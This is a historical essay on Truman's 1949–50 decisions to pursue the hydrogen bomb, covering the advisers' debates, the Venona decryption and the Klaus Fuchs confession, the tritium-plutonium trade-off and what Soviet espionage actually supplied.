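Their pledge needed no inspectors, because nobody could be confident in a Super without exploding one. A country that cheated would have to test its bomb, and other countries would probably detect the test, as the U.S. Air Force had just detected the first Soviet atomic test. If the Soviets did cheat, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

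Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if Moscow refused to sign. The body of the GAC report describes the minority's position as a commitment conditional on the Soviet response, which implies that a refusal would free the United States to go ahead.

### The commissioners divide and a senator talks

The five commissioners could not agree either, and on November 9 Lilienthal sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), setting out their differences. It began with their shared premises. All five thought that the Super had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years, that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build one in about the same time, and that the United States could detect a Soviet test. A Super program might not greatly increase the area that the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with putting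 the same effort into fission bombs. Since a ship could deliver a bomb too large for any plane, the weapon might even leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union.

Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time" and wanted Truman to say so publicly. Lilienthal mainly argued that a Super program would not make the country stronger overall and would set back the administration's work for peace, since much of the world would conclude that the United States was resigned to war. He added that Americans already overvalued the atomic bomb as a cheap way to be safe, and that the program would worsen this. Smyth thought a refusal would be a gesture of good faith that could help restart talks on international control, and would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

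Commissioners Gordon Dean and Strauss both disagreed. Dean, a lawyer who had once been McMahon's law partner, argued that a public refusal could give the Soviets a monopoly and would shake Western Europe's confidence. But the two men proposed that Truman first approach the Soviets through secret diplomatic channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction. He would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb only if that failed or looked unlikely to work soon, and if the Defense Department agreed.

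The commissioners urged Truman to decide soon because they did not think the question would stay secret. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee had come back from Los Alamos and Berkeley enthusiastic about an immediate program, and McMahon planned to convene the full committee within weeks. The commissioners warned that if the President did not explain the facts himself, the public would learn them from leaks and inflammatory speeches.

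On November 1 Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, went on television to argue for strict atomic secrecy. While complaining that scientists wanted to give secrets away, he revealed that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Few people seem to have noticed until the *Washington Post* reported it on November 18. The next day Truman referred the question of the Super to a special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson.

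After that, the argument was partly public. The Charlotte News (1950) reported on January 19 that Truman had refused to tell a press conference whether he would order full production of the hydrogen bomb, and had said he was not considering direct negotiations with the Russians about it. Unless he was hiding an approach to them, he was no longer considering the course that Dean and Strauss had recommended in November.

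### The case for going ahead

On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) sent Secretary Johnson a one-page memorandum. They concluded first that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a thermonuclear weapon when the United States did not. They added that an American decision not to develop the weapon would not stop others from doing so. They thought these considerations decisively outweighed any social, psychological or moral objection.

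The Joint Chiefs asked only to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. They called this an "imperative necessity" because defense planning, preparations for retaliation and the direction of research all depended on the answer. They thought the weapon, if feasible, might deter war and would add flexibility if war came. Unlike the GAC, they believed that at high yields the Super promised to destroy more area than fission bombs for a given amount of ore and plant capacity. They also thought the government could keep the whole subject secret, although the *Post* had by then printed Senator Johnson's remarks.

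Two days later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) no longer proposed approaching Moscow first. He wanted the President to order development "at highest priority", subject only to the Defense Department's judgment of the weapon's military value and the State Department's advice on the diplomatic consequences.

Some of his reasons were weak. He argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds, and quoted George Washington on religion and national morality in support. But the Fermi–Rabi pledge relied on detection, not on Soviet morality. He also cited the naval ratios of the 1920s as evidence that the United States never let itself be less well armed than others, but those ratios came from a treaty in which the major naval powers agreed to limit their fleets.

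His other points were stronger. He reported new studies showing that it would take many hundreds of Supers, rather than ten or so, to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, which undercut one of the GAC's fears. He reminded Truman that in June 1945 a scientific panel that included some of the GAC's current members had recommended work on thermonuclear reactions. He answered Smyth's claim that a refusal would be easy to reverse. He argued that if the United States renounced the Super and then changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take the reversal as a sign that the United States meant to attack.

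| Who | Recommendation | Role of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| GAC majority (six members) | Commit never to develop the Super | None; the commitment is unconditional |
| Fermi and Rabi | Declare it wrong and invite a mutual pledge | Its answer to the pledge matters |
| Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Do not develop it now, and announce this | Smyth would renew negotiations and review the decision if they failed |
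| Dean and Strauss, November 9 | Try secret diplomacy, then develop it if that fails | Its refusal triggers development |
| Joint Chiefs, November 23 | Find out whether it is feasible | Assumed able to build one, whatever the United States does |
| Strauss, November 25 | Develop it at highest priority | Assumed to be working on one already |

### What each side assumed about the Soviets

The GAC majority wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce a Super within a decade. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear device less than four years later. At about 400 kilotons, it was not a Super in the committee's sense, but in November 1955, six years after the report, they tested one of more than a megaton. The majority was too optimistic, although it had claimed only uncertainty.

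Strauss made the opposite mistake. He estimated that development would take about two years and reasoned that a Soviet program begun some years earlier might be nearly complete. The Soviets were not close to a working weapon in 1949, and the United States needed almost exactly three years, the minimum in the commissioners' memorandum. None of these estimates deserves much credit for accuracy, since they all concerned a design that turned out not to work. Both sides quoted "better than even" odds for the Super, but the device the United States exploded in 1952 used the Teller–Ulam design, which nobody had thought of when the estimates were made.

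Strauss and the Joint Chiefs had a stronger case when they claimed that American restraint alone would not stop the Soviets. Soviet physicists had been working on thermonuclear designs since 1948, well before any American decision, and a statement from Truman would probably not have led Stalin to stop them. This is a good argument against the GAC majority's plan but a much weaker one against the Fermi–Rabi plan, since a country can have a research program and still agree not to test. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs argued only against *unilateral* renunciation, and they did not address the idea that a mutual pledge could be checked by detecting tests.

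Nobody proposed such a pledge to Stalin, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted it. Negotiations on atomic control since 1946 had given little reason for hope, and Dean, who wanted to try, thought the prospect of agreement "not good". But making the offer would have had few drawbacks, and a refusal would have strengthened the case for going ahead.

The two sides could also agree about Soviet abilities and still disagree about policy. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth accepted that the Soviets could probably build a Super about as fast as the United States could, but they opposed building one because they thought atomic bombs were enough to deter a country that had Supers. The Joint Chiefs found a Soviet monopoly intolerable partly because of its effect on allies and planners, even before anyone used the weapon. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later history, summarizes the advocates'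 fear that holding back meant at best accepting second-class status and at worst surrender, and it judges in hindsight that the GAC was basically right. The fission bomb of 1952 supports that judgment, since it yielded about 500 kilotons and a few of them could have destroyed any Soviet city. But the comparison of damage areas might not have reassured allies.

### The special committee and the meeting of January 31

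The special committee met as a group only twice, on December 22 and on the morning of January 31, because Johnson and Lilienthal were so far apart. Acheson and his staff worked out the recommendation largely by dealing with each man separately. Lilienthal was a lame duck because he had already announced his departure from the AEC. *David E. Lilienthal*, an encyclopedia article, adds that secrecy kept him from finding allies and that his arguments lost force as he repeated them.

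Lilienthal's record of January 31 is the fullest account of how the decision was made. At the morning meeting, he argued that the government should review its whole military strategy before deciding on the Super, because an order to proceed would settle the most important question in advance. Acheson agreed with much of this but thought pressure in Congress and the press had made delay impossible. Lilienthal signed the recommendation and asked for a chance to explain his doubts to the President.

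Shortly after noon the three men went to see Truman. When Lilienthal began to state his objections, Truman cut him off. He said they might have been able to examine the matter quietly if Senator Johnson had not spoken about it on television, but there had been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere since then that he had no alternative. He recalled that people had also predicted the end of the world when he decided to help Greece, but it had not come. The meeting lasted only a few minutes. Fuchs had confessed in London four days earlier, but Lilienthal's account of the meeting does not mention him.

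If this account is accurate, the leak strongly affected the timing of the decision, and perhaps whether Truman heard the arguments at all. But it comes from one witness, who had lost the argument and disliked the public clamor. Truman may also have been blaming a senator to soften the blow. The Joint Chiefs had given him a military reason that did not depend on the leak, and the recommendation was already signed when he spoke. The participants also later remembered Lilienthal's position differently. He had appeared to support the recommendation while trying to record a dissent, and memoranda filed afterward added to the confusion.

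### The secret order and the public statement

According to NonPro Archive, Truman's feasibility order, a letter to Lilienthal, had the AEC and the Defense Department jointly decide the scale and pace of the work. It also barred officials from releasing anything more about the project without the President's approval. A later memorandum by Foster, who was by then acting Secretary of Defense, recalls that the letter also called for work on the weapon's non-nuclear parts and the means of carrying it to a target, alongside the feasibility work (*Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*).

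Truman also ordered the strategic review that Lilienthal had wanted to come first. He directed Acheson and Johnson to re-examine American objectives in peace and war in light of the Soviet Union's probable fission bombs and possible thermonuclear ones. The National Security Council had already called for a general study of this kind on January 5, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* notes. The review produced the council's *NSC 68* (1950), which reached Truman in April, after he had approved the crash program.

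Unlike the letter, the public statement did not use the word "feasibility" or mention the Defense Department's part in setting the pace. Truman said only that the AEC was to "continue its work" on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He referred to the strategic review only by promising to keep examining whatever affected the administration's plans for peace and the country's security.

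Almost everyone read Truman's sentence as a new decision, though "continue" could be taken to mean that nothing had changed, since Los Alamos had been studying the Super on a small scale for years. *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), an Oregon newspaper article of February 6, calls it a "fateful order" to go ahead with a bomb theoretically 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bomb. It quotes the Senate majority leader, Scott Lucas, praying that the country would never have to use it, and reports that the Joint Committee was urging "utmost speed". In London, The Spectator (1950) quoted the sentence and concluded that Truman had answered "Yes" to the question of whether to try to build the bomb.

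The debate since November largely explains this. Newspapers had been asking for weeks whether Truman would order the hydrogen bomb, so readers took whatever he said as a yes or a no. The wording encouraged this reading because it listed the hydrogen bomb with weapons that the United States was already making. Officials could not correct the impression because the secret letter barred them from saying more.

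The public reading was also closer to the truth than the difference in wording suggests. The GAC and the commissioners had told the government that only a full test could show whether the weapon worked, so an order to find out was in practice an order to build at least one, if possible. The instruction to work on bomb parts and delivery at the same time made little sense unless officials expected success. But the public was mistaken about how much anyone knew. Readers in February could easily have supposed that scientists had a design and were waiting for permission. Six months later, after Truman had raised the work to a crash program, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still concluded that it was impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible.

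## The exposure of Klaus Fuchs and the crash program of March 1950

British police arrested Klaus Fuchs on February 2, 1950, two days after Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. American and British investigators had suspected him since the previous September. His arrest alarmed Washington partly because he had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946. On March 10, Truman secretly approved an all-out hydrogen bomb program. Historians generally accept that the Fuchs case influenced the March decision, but they disagree about whether Truman already knew of the case when he decided in January to continue the work.

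### How Venona led to Fuchs

During the Second World War, Soviet officials in New York reported to Moscow by enciphered telegram, and the cable companies gave copies to the American government. Army codebreakers began studying the telegrams in 1943, in the project later known as Venona.

A Soviet clerk enciphered a message in two steps. He replaced the words with number groups from a codebook, and then added a string of random digits from a page of a "one-time pad". The clerk in Moscow had the same page and subtracted the digits again. If nobody ever reuses a page, an outsider cannot break the message. Early in 1942, however, the Soviet office that made the pads printed tens of thousands of pages twice. Write *p* for the coded message, *k* for the random digits and *c* for the telegram as sent, adding each digit separately and dropping any carry. For two telegrams that used the same page:

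*c*₁ = *p*₁ + *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ + *k*, so *c*₁ − *c*₂ = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Subtracting one telegram from the other removed the random digits. The codebreakers could then guess a likely phrase in one message and see whether it made sense of the other. They still had to reconstruct the codebook, so they read most of the messages only in fragments, years after the Soviets sent them.

Meredith Gardner, an Army linguist, began reading parts of the telegrams in 1946, and from 1948 Robert Lamphere of the FBI helped him match the fragments to real people. In 1949 they read part of a telegram from June 1944 that described a scientific paper on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. Fuchs had written the paper while working in New York with the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

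This did not prove that Fuchs was the spy, since a colleague could have passed on his paper. For a time the investigators also considered the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the same problem. But according to another telegram, the agent had a sister in the United States, and Fuchs had a sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In September 1949 the FBI told British intelligence that Fuchs was a suspect. By then he was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center.

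The American government therefore learned of the Soviet bomb and a probable spy at Los Alamos within a few weeks of each other. News of the bomb reached the President and then the public, but only the codebreakers, the FBI and their British counterparts knew about the suspected spy.

### The confession and the trial

MI5, the British security service, tapped Fuchs's telephone, opened his mail and had him followed. It learned nothing useful, because he had stopped meeting his Soviet contact earlier in the year. Without a confession, MI5 had only the decrypts, and neither government was willing to produce them in court.

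Fuchs gave MI5 a pretext for questioning him. In October he told Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, that his father was taking a university post in Leipzig, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and asked whether this affected his own position. On December 21 William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, came to Harwell, ostensibly to discuss the father, and then accused Fuchs of spying for the Soviet Union in New York. Fuchs denied it that day and in two later interviews.

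Skardon could not show Fuchs any evidence, so a confession depended on what Fuchs thought MI5 had. In January Fuchs also learned that he would have to leave Harwell because of his father's move. On January 24 he asked to see Skardon again and confessed. Three days later he dictated and signed a statement at the War Office in London, and on January 30 he gave the technical details to Michael Perrin, an official of the British atomic program.

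The confession might have been inadmissible. English judges excluded confessions that officials had obtained with a promise, and Fuchs seems to have believed for a time that he might keep his job if he told the truth. Fuchs pleaded guilty, so no judge had to rule on this. On March 1, after a trial of less than an hour and a half, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

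Fuchs's fourteen-year sentence was the maximum under the Official Secrets Act for passing secrets to a country that was not an enemy. He had apparently expected the death penalty, but the Soviet Union had been Britain's ally when he did most of his spying, and the prosecution did not charge him with treason. The four charges covered meetings in Birmingham, New York, Boston and Berkshire between 1943 and 1947. All of them were based on his own statement, so the prosecution never had to explain why MI5 had suspected him.

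Protecting Venona was reasonable because the codebreakers were still working on other telegrams and hoped to identify more agents, but Soviet intelligence already knew about the project. William Weisband, a linguist in the Army's codebreaking unit, had told his Soviet contacts about it, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for Moscow, received a briefing on it in the autumn of 1949. Most of the American government, however, did not know about Venona, and the American public did not learn of it until 1995.

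### Who knew before January 31

The FBI had suspected Fuchs for four months by the time Truman met the special committee on January 31, but it may not have told anyone who was deciding about the Super. According to an FBI memorandum of October 1949, General Bradley took responsibility for telling the President anything in the decrypts that he needed to know. Truman may therefore have heard nothing about Fuchs during the investigation.

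Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, a history of the scientists' part in the hydrogen bomb, conclude that Truman learned of the espionage on February 1, the day after his announcement. They cite a memorandum Hoover wrote that day. They reject the physicist Herbert York's claim, in his 1976 book on the decision, that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal all knew by January 31. They find no contemporary evidence for it and a good deal against it.

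Coffey, a historian of science, takes the opposite view in a short essay, *Building the hydrogen bomb*, writing that Truman learned of the confession just days before the meeting and knew that many people would blame Fuchs for the Soviet bomb. He gives no source. The essay also wrongly describes Senator McMahon, a Democrat, as a conservative Republican.

| Person | Earliest dated evidence | What it shows |
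|---|---|---|
| Hoover | September 1949 | The FBI suspects Fuchs and tells the British |
| Truman | February 1, 1950 | Hoover's memorandum, as Galison and Bernstein read it |
| Strauss | February 2 | He discusses the case with Hoover |
| Lilienthal | February 2 | His diary records hearing the news from Strauss |
| Acheson | February 3 | He writes a note about a further detail of the case |

The evidence is strongest for Lilienthal. "The roof fell in today," he wrote in his diary on February 2, and he called the news a world catastrophe. It seems unlikely that he had already known for several days. He had spent January 31 with both Acheson and Johnson.

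Acheson's note is weaker evidence. In the copy held by the Truman Library (1950), Acheson tells an aide that Stephen Early of the Defense Department had "added" something about Fuchs that Acheson had not known. Acheson had therefore heard about Fuchs by February 3, but the note does not show when he first did. It suggests that he was still collecting basic facts. Early had told him that Fuchs returned to the United States in 1947 and attended AEC conferences. A Mr. Wilson, presumably Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, had admitted Fuchs on the strength of letters he brought, and nobody had informed the FBI.

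The documents leave some doubt about Truman, because Hoover or an adviser could have spoken to him privately between January 27 and January 31 without leaving a record. But anyone who thinks this happened has to explain why Hoover's memorandum and the AEC commissioners' reactions all date from February 1 or later.

Even if Truman did know, it probably made little difference to the January decision. On January 19, before Fuchs had confessed to anyone, Acheson recorded Truman's view that the Joint Chiefs' latest paper in favor of the hydrogen bomb "made a lot of sense". Galison and Bernstein call his approval virtually inevitable by the time he met the committee. According to Hoover, Strauss said on February 2 that the case would "very much reinforce the hands of the President" on the decision, which suggests that he saw it as support for a decision already made.

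Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), leave open whether Fuchs affected Truman's January order but are certain that he influenced the one Truman gave six weeks later.

### Fuchs and the Super become one story

The AEC's commissioners agreed that linking Fuchs to the hydrogen bomb "appeared undesirable", and their press release of February 3 mentioned his work at Los Alamos but not the Super. But within a day, some newspapers reported that he had given away America's hydrogen bomb secrets. Senator Millard Tydings, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said publicly that the Soviets might save "perhaps a year or more".

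Few officials could say whether this was right, but McMahon, Strauss and Johnson assumed the worst. Oppenheimer doubted the claim and said so at a meeting of State and Defense Department officials on February 27, but he had already lost the argument over the Super and his advice carried less weight.

Strauss also hoped that the case would silence or convert the weapon's opponents. He told Hoover that it would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". In March he planned to show parts of the confession to Hans Bethe, who had run the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked. According to Hoover, Strauss believed that this would "straighten Bethe out" and have a good effect on other physicists. Galison and Bernstein found that the case did not change the minds of Bethe, Conant or Oppenheimer.

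The Fuchs case did not make the general public more eager for the hydrogen bomb either. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement, 48 percent of Americans favored going ahead and 45 percent favored seeking an agreement with the Soviets first. In March, after weeks of headlines about Fuchs, 68 percent favored seeking international control before proceeding and 23 percent were against, though most respondents still expected such an attempt to fail. The wording of the two questions may have differed. But if Truman felt pressure after the Fuchs case to go faster, it came from the military and Congress rather than from the average voter.

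### General Loper's estimate

Brigadier General Herbert Loper was a member of the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the armed services in dealings with the AEC. On February 16 he wrote a memorandum about the most the Soviets could have achieved if they had begun a serious effort during the war, with information from Fuchs and perhaps other spies, and had kept it hidden. The CIA's analysts had started instead from evidence of Soviet factories.

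He concluded that, on those assumptions, the Soviets might have as many atomic bombs as the United States, or more, and might be producing them as fast. They might even be producing hydrogen bombs already.

Loper's estimate was badly wrong. The United States had roughly 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949. The Soviet Union had only begun separating plutonium in February 1949, and it had no hydrogen bomb of any kind until 1953. Loper could not have known those Soviet dates, but there were reasons for doubt even at the time. A hidden stockpile of that size would have needed large reactors or enrichment plants running for years, which Fuchs could not supply. The United States had detected only one Soviet test, six months earlier, and few designers would have trusted an untested hydrogen bomb.

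Loper's argument had some merit. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion as well as bomb design, so he could have helped the Soviets with enrichment too. The American detection system was new and might have missed an earlier explosion. The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb had also just proved almost four years too late, and the agency had based it on the kind of evidence that Loper set aside. After that underestimate, officials had little confidence in anyone who told them that a high estimate was implausible.

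The trouble with Loper's estimate came afterward. He had described a maximum, which can help a planner who wants to know how bad things might be. But a maximum does not show how likely the worst case is, and a government that plans around it will tend to treat it as the expected case. Loper's maximum was closer to the Soviet government's boast that it had possessed the secret since 1947 than to any American intelligence estimate.

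### From the Joint Chiefs' request to Truman's approval

On February 24 the Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out effort to develop hydrogen bombs and the means to produce and deliver them. In November they had asked only for an effort to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was possible. No scientific result in those three months explains the change. Secretary Johnson passed the request to Truman, who sent it to the special committee.

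The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a published collection of documents from 1950, shows that the Fuchs case had become part of the government's deliberations on the hydrogen bomb. It includes a memorandum by an aide to Acheson that the department filed under Fuchs's name on February 13. Next come two memoranda from James Lay, who had succeeded Souers as executive secretary of the National Security Council, one of them addressed to the President, and then the special committee's report.

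The committee's membership had changed since its January meeting. Lilienthal had left the AEC in mid-February, and Henry Smyth, the new acting chairman, replaced him on the committee. Smyth had opposed the Super in November, but at a secret hearing on January 27 he implied that he might now support it.

A new military study may have mattered as much as the Fuchs case. On February 10 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which assessed weapons for the Joint Chiefs, reported on how well American bombers could carry out an atomic offensive against the Soviet Union. Galison and Bernstein describe the assessment as bleak, and argue that the Fuchs case "pushed" Truman's hand but that other factors, including this assessment, forced it. An officer who doubted that atomic bombing would win a war could want a bigger bomb even if he believed nothing Loper had written.

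The committee reported on March 9. It found that the feasibility tests were already moving about as fast as the scientists could manage, and that the government could save time only by preparing to produce the weapon's materials before it knew the results. Truman approved this the next day without announcing it.

| | Feasibility order, January 31 | Crash program, March 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AEC was to do | Find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible | Prepare to produce the weapon as well |
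| Production | Left open | To be prepared for before anyone knew whether the weapon would work |
| Pace | For the AEC and the Defense Department to settle together | All-out |
| Announcement | A public statement the same day | None |

The January papers had treated production as a separate question. In a passage that NSC 68 later quoted, the special committee had asked whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge "more fundamental decisions", including whether to stockpile the weapon if a test succeeded. Acheson had wanted the committee to recommend explicitly that Truman put off any decision on producing hydrogen bombs, but he gave way when Johnson objected. So on January 31 Truman had neither approved production nor ruled it out, though he had already allowed work on delivering the weapon.

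Galison and Bernstein conclude that Truman's March order virtually committed the United States to mass-producing the weapon if it could be made. That is a fair reading, although a future President could still have stopped the plants. Truman gave the order without waiting for the strategic review he had requested in January.

### What a kilogram of tritium cost

The most important material to prepare was tritium, which was to ignite the Super's deuterium. Only reactors could make tritium in quantity, and making it reduced their plutonium output.

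Both materials cost neutrons. A nucleus of lithium-6 that absorbs one neutron breaks up and leaves one nucleus of tritium, which has a mass of 3 units. A nucleus of uranium-238 that absorbs one neutron turns within days into plutonium-239, with a mass of 239. A reactor that spends its spare neutrons on lithium therefore gives up about

239 ÷ 3 ≈ 80

kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of tritium. Hirsch and Mathews give a figure of about 70 kilograms, presumably because a real reactor does not use its neutrons equally well in both cases. They say that this is enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs, or a little under 6 kilograms apiece. The Nagasaki bomb used slightly more than that.

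The choice between tritium and plutonium was not secret. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a collection of background papers for its members, former AEC commissioner Robert Bacher explains that making tritium meant giving up plutonium.

How much this mattered depended on how much tritium each Super needed. In December 1949 Lee DuBridge, president of Caltech and a member of the GAC, had estimated how many atomic bombs could be made with the resources needed for one Super. He reckoned that its fission trigger and related parts would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, and that its tritium would take the reactor time of another four, for a total of eight. He thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do the same damage as one Super to any realistic target. After allowing for extra time and effort, he concluded that the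 Super would destroy two or three times as much area for the same resources, which he did not think was a large advantage.

At twelve atomic bombs per kilogram, DuBridge's four bombs' worth of tritium comes to about a third of a kilogram. The table uses the same rate and keeps all his figures except the amount of tritium.

| Tritium in one Super | Plutonium given up | Atomic bombs given up for the tritium | Total cost in atomic bombs |
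|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of a kilogram | 23 kg | 4 | 8 |
| 1 kilogram | 70 kg | 12 | 16 |
| 2 kilograms | 140 kg | 24 | 28 |
| 3 kilograms | 210 kg | 36 | 40 |

DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could replace one Super. If a Super needed a little over 2 kilograms of tritium, making it would take as much reactor output as making the plutonium for those thirty bombs. If it needed more, building one would reduce the total destruction the United States could inflict. This comparison leaves out delivery. It is easier to get one plane through than thirty, though DuBridge argued that both would need about the same number of escorts.

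Tritium also decays, with half of it gone in a little over twelve years, while plutonium-239 lasts for thousands of years. A 1-kilogram stock loses about 55 grams in the first year. Replacing that loss every year takes neutrons that could have made nearly 4 kilograms of plutonium, more than half the amount in an atomic bomb.

When Truman approved the crash program, nobody had a reliable figure for how much tritium the Super would need. The estimate from Teller's group was much too low. Calculations that Ulam and Everett finished in June showed that the Super would need what Bethe later called "spectacular" quantities, enough to make its economic soundness "highly questionable". Further calculations by Fermi and Ulam that year suggested that the deuterium would probably not keep burning even if the tritium ignited it.

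In August, Teller and the physicist John Wheeler still listed the amount of tritium as an open question. According to their report for Los Alamos, a test in the spring of 1951 would show what it took to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, but not whether a flame could travel down a cylinder of pure deuterium.

These discoveries might have come before the decision. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Ulam, Everett and Fermi could have done the calculations earlier, because the data they used already existed. Richard Garwin, who designed the experiment that measured how readily the fuel reacted, thought the measurements could also have been made earlier. He suspected that some people, maybe Teller, preferred optimistic numbers to the facts. Both men were speaking decades later, and Bethe had opposed the program. Still, the calculations would have cost very little compared with a reactor.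 If the AEC had insisted on them in February, the laboratory might have learned, before Truman decided whether to prepare for production, that it did not know how to design the weapon.

### Recruiting physicists and building reactors

The all-out program immediately ran short of physicists. In a March article, Teller told his colleagues that they had been "out on a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles that many of them had been studying since the war. He called them back to the weapons laboratories, but few came. Bethe wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He refused to discuss it, though he said that a war might change his mind. Bradbury found that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'" and that Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come under the current circumstances.

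Bradbury blamed secrecy for some of the difficulty in recruiting theoreticians. On March 27 he cabled the AEC that the best way to attract them would be to tell scientists the real state of the work, which needed ideas more than engineering. He thought an official statement would probably tell "Uncle Joe" (Stalin) very little he did not already know or suspect. Truman's January letter barred the AEC from making such a statement without his approval. The order was meant to protect the program, but it kept possible recruits believing that Los Alamos had a design and only needed people to build it. Physicists who disliked the weapon had no reason to help build it, and those who might have come for a hard problem did not know the design was still unsolved.

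The laboratory's plan for 1950 had already described its thermonuclear work as almost the maximum possible effort, so the March order could do little to speed it up. The order had much more effect on production, where the AEC could spend money without waiting for a theory. If the AEC had made the Super's tritium in its existing reactors at Hanford, it would have had fewer atomic bombs in the meantime. In May 1950 it decided to build two new reactors at a new site.

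The Korean War began on June 25 and made the program larger. On July 25 Truman wrote to Crawford Greenewalt, president of the chemical company DuPont, asking the company to design, build and run the new site, which would produce both plutonium and tritium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History explains that the AEC decided against expanding Hanford because the range of Soviet aircraft had increased, and preferred places in the South and the Ohio valley. It chose land on the Savannah River in South Carolina.

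In October the AEC began a much larger expansion, with new uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio and two large plutonium reactors at Hanford. It also raised the number of reactors planned for Savannah River from two to five. The war brought in some of the scientists the program had lacked. Bethe agreed to consult after China entered the fighting, though he still hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

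The tritium problem then largely disappeared, because the Teller–Ulam design of 1951 did not need much tritium. The United States tested that design before any of the Savannah River reactors had started up. The reactors could also make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, and the AEC used them to make both materials during the 1950s. It had built them to use heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons and so leaves more for making either material.

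## What the spies gave the Soviet Union and what Washington thought they gave

The crash program of March 1950 relied on a guess about what Soviet scientists had done with the material Fuchs gave them. American officials knew which secrets he had seen and, after his confession, roughly which he had handed over, but they knew very little about the Soviet project. Russian archives opened decades later, and Soviet participants have since described much of it. The stolen material saved the Soviets perhaps two years on the fission bomb. It also persuaded Soviet leaders to take the hydrogen bomb seriously, but it led some of their best physicists to pursue a design that could not work.

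### What each spy supplied

Fuchs supplied the most. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, the method the United States later used for almost all its enrichment. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to that work, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff damage assessment. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and according to the online Nuclear Weapon Archive, he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Trinity test.

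In September 1945, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs also told his courier how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. *Early steps in the Cold War*, a short history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that machined uranium for bombs, says this let the Soviets estimate how many weapons the Americans could make. They could divide the output by the few kilograms in each bomb. Washington had no comparable figure for the Soviet Union.

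Hall volunteered material on implosion in November 1944, seven months before Fuchs handed over his full description. The Joint Committee's study does not list Hall because the government was keeping his case secret.

Greenglass worked on the molds for the explosive lenses, which focus the blast inward on the plutonium core. He gave Gold sketches of them and later a diagram of the whole bomb. The drawings were dramatic evidence in court, but the committee's staff ranked him last of the four spies they assessed. A Soviet official once asked him for the mathematical formula behind the lenses, but he could not supply it. After Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip west, his Soviet superior told him to see Fuchs again but said Greenglass was not worth another visit.

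Greenglass may still have been useful as a check on Fuchs. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* describes how Beria suspected in 1941 that reports of British and American atomic research were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Matching descriptions of the same bomb from three men who did not know about each other's spying would have been hard to dismiss as a trick.

### How the Soviet project used the design

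The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet designers still had to make the parts and confirm that the stolen data were right, and most of them did not know where the data came from. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, describes an example from the later hydrogen bomb work. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton, the chief bomb designer, asked Beria to let two theorists see intelligence on how readily deuterium and tritium react. Beria's officials refused because they did not want "extra" people to see the documents, and sent the numbers without naming the source. The numbers arrived on April 27, twelve days after an American journal published similar data.

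The design did not help the Soviets get plutonium. Their first small reactor started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes difficulties making plutonium and separating uranium, and says the first production reactor did not work satisfactorily until the fall of 1948. Reactors also needed uranium. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*, a Soviet task force hunted for refined uranium in Germany at the end of the war, and East German industry later mined and refined more.

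Fuchs's information on gaseous diffusion could not have brought the first test forward much either, because that bomb used plutonium. The Joint Committee's staff divided the Soviet problem into producing fissile material and designing a weapon, and observed that Fuchs knew much more about uranium-235 than about reactors, which produce plutonium.

A simple model shows how much a stolen design can save. Suppose a country has a usable design on date *D* and enough fissile material on date *M*. It can test on date *T*, whichever comes later:

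*T* = max(*D*, *M*)

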